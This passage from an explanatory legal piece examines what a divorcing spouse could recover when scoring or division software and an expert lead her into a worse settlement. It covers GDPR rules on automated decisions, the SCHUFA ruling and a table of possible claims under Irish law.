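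The ruling could matter to the disabled claimant if the case arose in the EU. Suppose an insurer buys a score for each claim, and its staff almost always stop paying benefits when the score is low. The company that calculates the scores might then be making automated decisions, even though an employee signs every letter, and the claimant could demand a human review. In 2025, the same court ruled in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people subject to such decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula alone is not enough.

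The GDPR also allows claims for financial loss caused by a breach, a kind of harm the Product Liability Directive leaves out. But it does not fit Ana's case well, because the software proposed a division and she and Ben decided whether to accept it. A court would have to stretch the SCHUFA ruling to say that someone had decided for her, even if she drew heavily on the score herself. An arbitrator who routinely adopts a program's percentage is much closer to the bank in SCHUFA.

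### What Ana could recover

Suppose Ana and Ben live in Ireland, where contract law broadly follows the English rules and EU law also applies. They hired the expert privately. Ben disclosed his pension, the program calculated correctly, and Ana signed the first package, which left her €40,000 worse off than an informed choice would have. An Irish court must be satisfied that a couple has made proper provision for each other before it grants a divorce, so a judge might notice that Ana has no pension. Suppose the judge still considers the division adequate and approves it.

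Ana then has no good case against Ben or the vendor. She may have one against the expert, depending on the answer to one question about the pension.

| What happened | Ana's best claim | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The expert never asked what the pension would pay | Negligence, against the expert | €28,000, if Ben had a 70 per cent chance of agreeing |
| The expert explained the pension, and Ana still gave it 20 points | None | Ana bears the loss |
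| Ben hid the pension statement | Non-disclosure, against Ben | The court may set the settlement aside |
| The program left out debts | Contract or negligence, depending on who bought the program and who should have noticed | Uncertain, and perhaps subject to a cap |
| Ana used a free program without an expert | Possibly contract, against the vendor | Little or nothing if the program worked as described |

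In the first row, €12,000 of the loss has no remedy because nobody can show that Ben would have agreed. She also gets no compensation for an honest misjudgement that a careful expert could not have prevented. The outcome in the last row is harsher because nobody promised to look for the mistake. Couples who choose a free program because they cannot afford an expert therefore also give up the most useful claim in the table.

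Smaller losses may have no practical remedy even when someone was clearly careless. If the first package had cost Ana €3,000, the same 70 per cent chance would make her claim worth €2,100, and she could easily spend more than that on a lawyer.
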